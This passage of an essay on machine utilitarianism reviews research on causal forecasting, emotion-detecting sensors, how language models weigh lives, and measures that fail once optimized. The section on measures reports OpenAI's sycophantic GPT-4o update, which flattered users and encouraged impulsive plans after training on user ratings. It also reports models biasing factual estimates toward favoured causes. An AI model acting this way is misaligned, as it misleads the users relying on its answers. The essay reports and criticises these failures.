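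A utilitarian needs a different kind of forecast, a forecast of what an act would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how much the two kinds can differ. The company's writer asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI disaster costing over a billion dollars, first if the United States paused the training of frontier models by the end of 2026 and then if it did not. The answers were 62 per cent and 8 per cent. The higher figure was based on the assumption that Congress would pass a pause only after a great shock, which would also make a disaster more likely to be found in the same world, and not on an expectation that the pause itself would cause disasters.

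The expected utility formula uses the probability of an outcome "given" the act. If a disaster counts as −1,000 units, a program that used those figures as the probabilities would calculate an expected loss of 620 units with a pause and 80 without one, and would recommend against the pause for no good reason. The formula needs the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent were to perform the act, with everything before the act unchanged.

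FutureSearch addresses this by telling its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works about as well as a great human adviser, but offers no controlled comparison. It also restricts the method to cases with one decider, full background information and an imminent decision that is hard to reverse. These conditions fit a grant-maker's choice but often not a government's.

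Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best humans. Causal forecasts are hard to test in the real world because nobody sees what the other option would have led to. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one decision changed.

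Forecasts over decades are even less tested. Progress in AI has also repeatedly surprised good forecasters. As an example of forecasters underestimating it, Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026 they saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

Greater ability can make some forecasts worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics and asked for probabilistic forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. In each simulation, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, so the more capable models tended to do worse. When the growth before the fall was linear, the correlation was +0.61.

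The more capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their highest estimates to follow it. The same happened with 1,339 American measles outbreaks from before the vaccine, where more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Telling the models what the data described restored the more capable models' advantage for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks.

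Scores on yes-or-no questions don't reveal this fault. Suppose two forecasters both say there is a 90 per cent chance of more than 1,000 cases, but one puts the top of the likely range at 5,000 and the other at 50,000. If 2,000 people fall ill, both forecasters get the same score. But a hospital that prepared for the higher figure might have cancelled ten times as many operations as one that prepared for the lower. Expected utility depends on how bad outcomes are as well as whether they pass a threshold, so a forecaster with an excellent record on such questions can still mislead a utilitarian.

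We do not know how much forecasting can still improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. The case for levelling off includes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6 per cent.

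### Reading feelings

The ideal observer is also vividly aware of what everyone feels. The most familiar way to give a machine something similar is to point a camera at people's faces. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 per cent of the time. People also scowl when they concentrate, feel confused or hear a bad joke.

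Those facts limit how well even a camera that never misses a scowl can detect anger. Suppose a worker is angry 10 per cent of the time, and scowls 30 per cent of the time when angry and 10 per cent of the time when not. In 1,000 moments, there will be 30 scowls with anger and 90 without, so the worker will be angry during only one scowl in four.

Later work has mostly supported the review. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that people who felt one of six basic emotions showed the full predicted expression about 13 per cent of the time, and at least part of it about 23 per cent. How strongly people said they felt an emotion correlated at 0.30 with how strongly their faces showed it. In the same year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of expression tend to occur in similar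 situations around the world. This is evidence that faces carry information about events such as weddings and fireworks, but the study did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

Machines can detect signs in facial expressions that people miss. In 2014 Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed volunteers who either had an arm in ice water or were pretending to be in pain. A computer distinguished real from faked expressions with 85 per cent accuracy, while human observers reached 55 per cent after training. The computer only had to choose between two known conditions, which is much easier than estimating how much pain a stranger feels.

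Machines also struggle to recognise emotion in voices. In a 2024 contest to recognise eight emotions in podcast recordings, the winning system scored about 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The correct answers came from listeners, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the system agreed with them.

Wearable sensors avoid the problem of interpreting expressions, but a fast heartbeat can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. In a study published in 2025, Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues had about 800 young adults wear a Garmin watch for three months and report several times a day how they felt. The watch's stress scores were almost unrelated to the stress people reported. The Utilibot's sensors would have had a similar difficulty once its designer moved on from measuring bodily health to measuring how people feel about their lives.

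Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six language models averaged 81 per cent on five written tests of emotional understanding, compared with 56 per cent for people. In these tests, the test-taker reads about a situation and says what someone would probably feel or what would help. This measures knowledge of typical reactions, which is useful for predicting how an act will affect people in general but is a poor guide to anyone who reacts unusually.

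Brain signals come closest to Edgeworth's imaginary hedonimeter. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues identified a pattern in brain scans that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94 per cent sensitivity and specificity. A utilitarian deciding which of two people should get a painkiller, however, needs to compare their pain. When Xiaochun Han and colleagues later tested the same pattern on 295 people, it was much better at tracking changes in one person's reported pain, with an effect size of 1.45 standard deviations, than at predicting which people reported more pain, where the effect size was 0.49.

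In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported predicting the severity of four patients' chronic pain from recordings by electrodes implanted in their brains, but they had to train a separate model for each patient on that patient's own reports. Activity in the brain regions usually associated with pain also does not guarantee that a person feels pain. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues found that normally painful stimuli activated these regions in two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth.

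Sensors may help most with those who cannot speak. In 2017 Caroline Hartley and colleagues described a pattern of electrical activity in newborns' brains that grew with the intensity of a painful stimulus and shrank when doctors applied a local anaesthetic. Such evidence would have helped doctors who once believed newborns felt little pain. But it does not show how a newborn's pain compares with an adult's.

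The law also restricts what a machine may look for. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not from written text. The Act's preamble cites weak science as one reason for the ban, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The preamble does not count pain or tiredness as emotions. A utilitarian could support the ban even if the sensors worked perfectly, because people who know a machine is reading their moods may be less happy and start hiding what they feel.

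### Weighing lives

A programmer can make a machine impartial by giving everyone's welfare the same weight, as JEREMY's programmers did. Language models have no line of code that sets these weights, so researchers have to infer them from the models' choices.

Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* in February 2025. They gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, putting each pair in both orders to allow for a bias towards the first or second option. They then assigned each outcome a utility μ and a degree of noise σ, so as to fit this formula:

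P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ turns a number into a probability, using the bell curve. If the two utilities are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If A's utility is higher by an amount equal to the square root, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' preferences fitted such utilities more closely, and the models mostly followed expected utility theory when outcomes were uncertain.

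The weights were far from equal, however. Arctotherium's *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* cites the best-known result, that GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life at roughly 20 American ones. The researchers found such exchange rates by asking about different numbers of people saved from a terminal illness and fitting a curve for each nationality. The curves were logarithmic, so saving 200 lives instead of 100 added as much utility as saving two instead of one. A utilitarian who thought the lives equally good would say the first difference was a hundred times as large as the second, so these utilities would be the wrong ones to add up even if the nationalities were weighted equally.

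The exchange rates also depended heavily on the wording. In the original experiment, the model was asked which of two states of the world it preferred, for example one in which some number of Americans are saved. A reader reran the experiment with the published code and added what would happen to the other group, so that each option stated who would live and who would die.

| Value of one life to GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
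|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |

A program that used the first column as weights would save one Japanese person over three Americans, since 3 × 0.16 is 0.48. With the second column, it would save the three Americans, who would together count for 1.8. The order of the three countries stayed the same. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. He added that letting the models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one. This helps anyone who wants equal weights, but it also means that how a model values people can depend on how long it reasons.

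Later studies confirm that the preferences exist but cast doubt on whether they are fixed. Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and again got some very unequal ratios. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context changes which countries a model prefers. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured a model's default choice, then added context that pushed it one way or the other. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, favoured an area of public housing over a wealthier one in 86 per cent of runs. A utilitarian may expect the same help to do more good for poorer people, so this result doesn't necessarily show partiality. To test for partiality, researchers would have to tell the model that the benefits were equal.

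An ideal observer's verdict would not depend on the language in which the facts were described. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the moral vocabulary in a description predicts whether a model will classify an act as permissible, but that this link differs between languages.

*Value Leakage* (2026) suggests that it is hard to keep a language model's values out of its factual estimates, even if the weighing is left to ordinary code that counts everyone equally. The researchers asked models to estimate a quantity, and said they would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The models' estimates shifted depending on which cause would benefit, although the right answer stayed the same. In an expected-utility calculation, such a model would count its values twice, once in the utilities and again in estimates that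 were supposed to be neutral.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would instead have to adopt its user's values, and current models are unreliable at that too. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 answers that three leading models gave to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. On average, the answers were more individualist than the people surveyed, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. For Japan, the answers were too collectivist, in line with an old stereotype. A Nigerian who asked such a model for advice might get another culture's priorities without realising it.

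### When the reading becomes the target

Even a good measure of welfare can fail once a machine optimizes for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

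Suppose, for simplicity, that a user's rating of an answer is its benefit plus its flattery. At first, benefits range from 0 to 10 and flattery only from 0 to 1. The highest-rated answer must then have a benefit of at least 9, so ratings are a good guide. Training then produces answers with a benefit of 2 and a flattery of 12. Their rating of 14 is higher than any earlier answer's, so the benefit of the top-rated answer falls from at least 9 to 2. The ratings are no noisier or harder to read than before, but the machine can now raise them through flattery far more than it could when people decided to trust them.

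A machine that measured pain from faces could go wrong in the same way. Its readings might match patients' reports well in trials, but a drug that paralysed the facial muscles would bring every reading to zero without reducing the pain. A brain scanner would be harder to fool, and a combination of different measures would be harder still. But researchers test a sensor on people in ordinary conditions, while a machine that searches for the best reading will tend to find the unusual conditions in which the sensor is wrong. Someone has to keep checking the readings against other evidence, particularly after a sudden improvement.

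### Empathy and judgement

The philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo argued in 2012 that no improvement in sensors would make a robot ethical. A robot measures variables and selects a response that its program allows. Ruffo thinks judgement also requires weighing reasons and imagining new solutions. People also have empathy to guide them.

One of Ruffo's examples is a crying baby. A robot could check whether the baby is hungry, dirty, tired or in pain, but she doubts it could tell that the baby is frightened or misses a favourite toy. Even if it could change a nappy, it could not give the affection that calms a child. Her other example is King Solomon, who had to decide which of two women was a baby's mother. He proposed cutting the baby in half, and gave it to the woman who would rather lose the child than see it die. She thinks he needed creativity and emotional intelligence to find that solution.

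The claim about the toy concerns prediction, and predicting a feeling does not require having it. A doctor can recognise the pain of a kidney stone without having had one. A machine that had observed many babies could learn that this one stops crying when the toy comes back. A planner can also represent the structure of Solomon's proposal, because it was an act meant to gain information. If the real mother would probably give up her claim and the other woman probably would not, making the threat is worth more than guessing, as long as nobody intends to carry it out.

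Ruffo was describing robots that chose among responses their programmers had entered, but the most capable systems no longer work that way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a writer who works with an AI forecasting company says he used to think machines would struggle because they lack the feel for events that people get from living. He now thinks this matters less, because people often use judgement in place of research that would take them too long, and a machine can do that research.

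Her point about affection still holds despite this reply. If babies do better in human arms, a robot that predicts correctly will predict that, and a utilitarian robot should count its own lack of warmth among the consequences and call a parent.

Ruffo also argues that a robot is not a moral agent because it is not free and cannot answer for what it does. Alan Winfield, who helped to build one of the robots that simulate the consequences of their actions, largely agrees. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he says his robot reasons about ethics in a limited sense but calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose its rules or justify its decisions. Moral agency matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but a robot's lack of it does not show that the robot picks the wrong act by the act-utilitarian criterion.

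Empathy may still matter for comparing feelings. Someone who judges another person's toothache can start from her own, the one case where she knows both the outward signs and how bad the feeling is. A machine without feelings has no such case. It could learn to predict people's pain ratings perfectly, such as a 7 from Ann and a 5 from Bob, without any evidence that Ann's pain is worse than Bob's. People are only slightly better off, because each knows only her own case and others may differ from it.

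### What a perfect sensor would miss

If engineers solved all these problems, they could build a sensor that accurately records every feeling in people and animals as it happens. The sensor would correct the report of the user of JEREMY who exaggerates his annoyance, and it would reveal unnoticed suffering. It would also improve forecasts, because researchers could see how past policies had affected people's feelings.

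The sensor would still record only what happens. If the nurse gives the painkiller to Bob, the sensor will show his relief but not the relief Ann would have felt, so the nurse has to predict Ann's relief to compare the two. The nurse could base that prediction on earlier patients like Ann, which works well for a common drug but badly for a decision nobody has faced before. The sensor also cannot record the feelings of people who do not exist yet, and they may be most of the people a long-lasting decision affects.

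Some of what utilitarians care about may also not affect anyone's experience. On some theories, Vera, the dying novelist, would benefit if her book came out after her death, and no sensor could detect that benefit. A complete record of feelings would also not supply the missing common unit of welfare.
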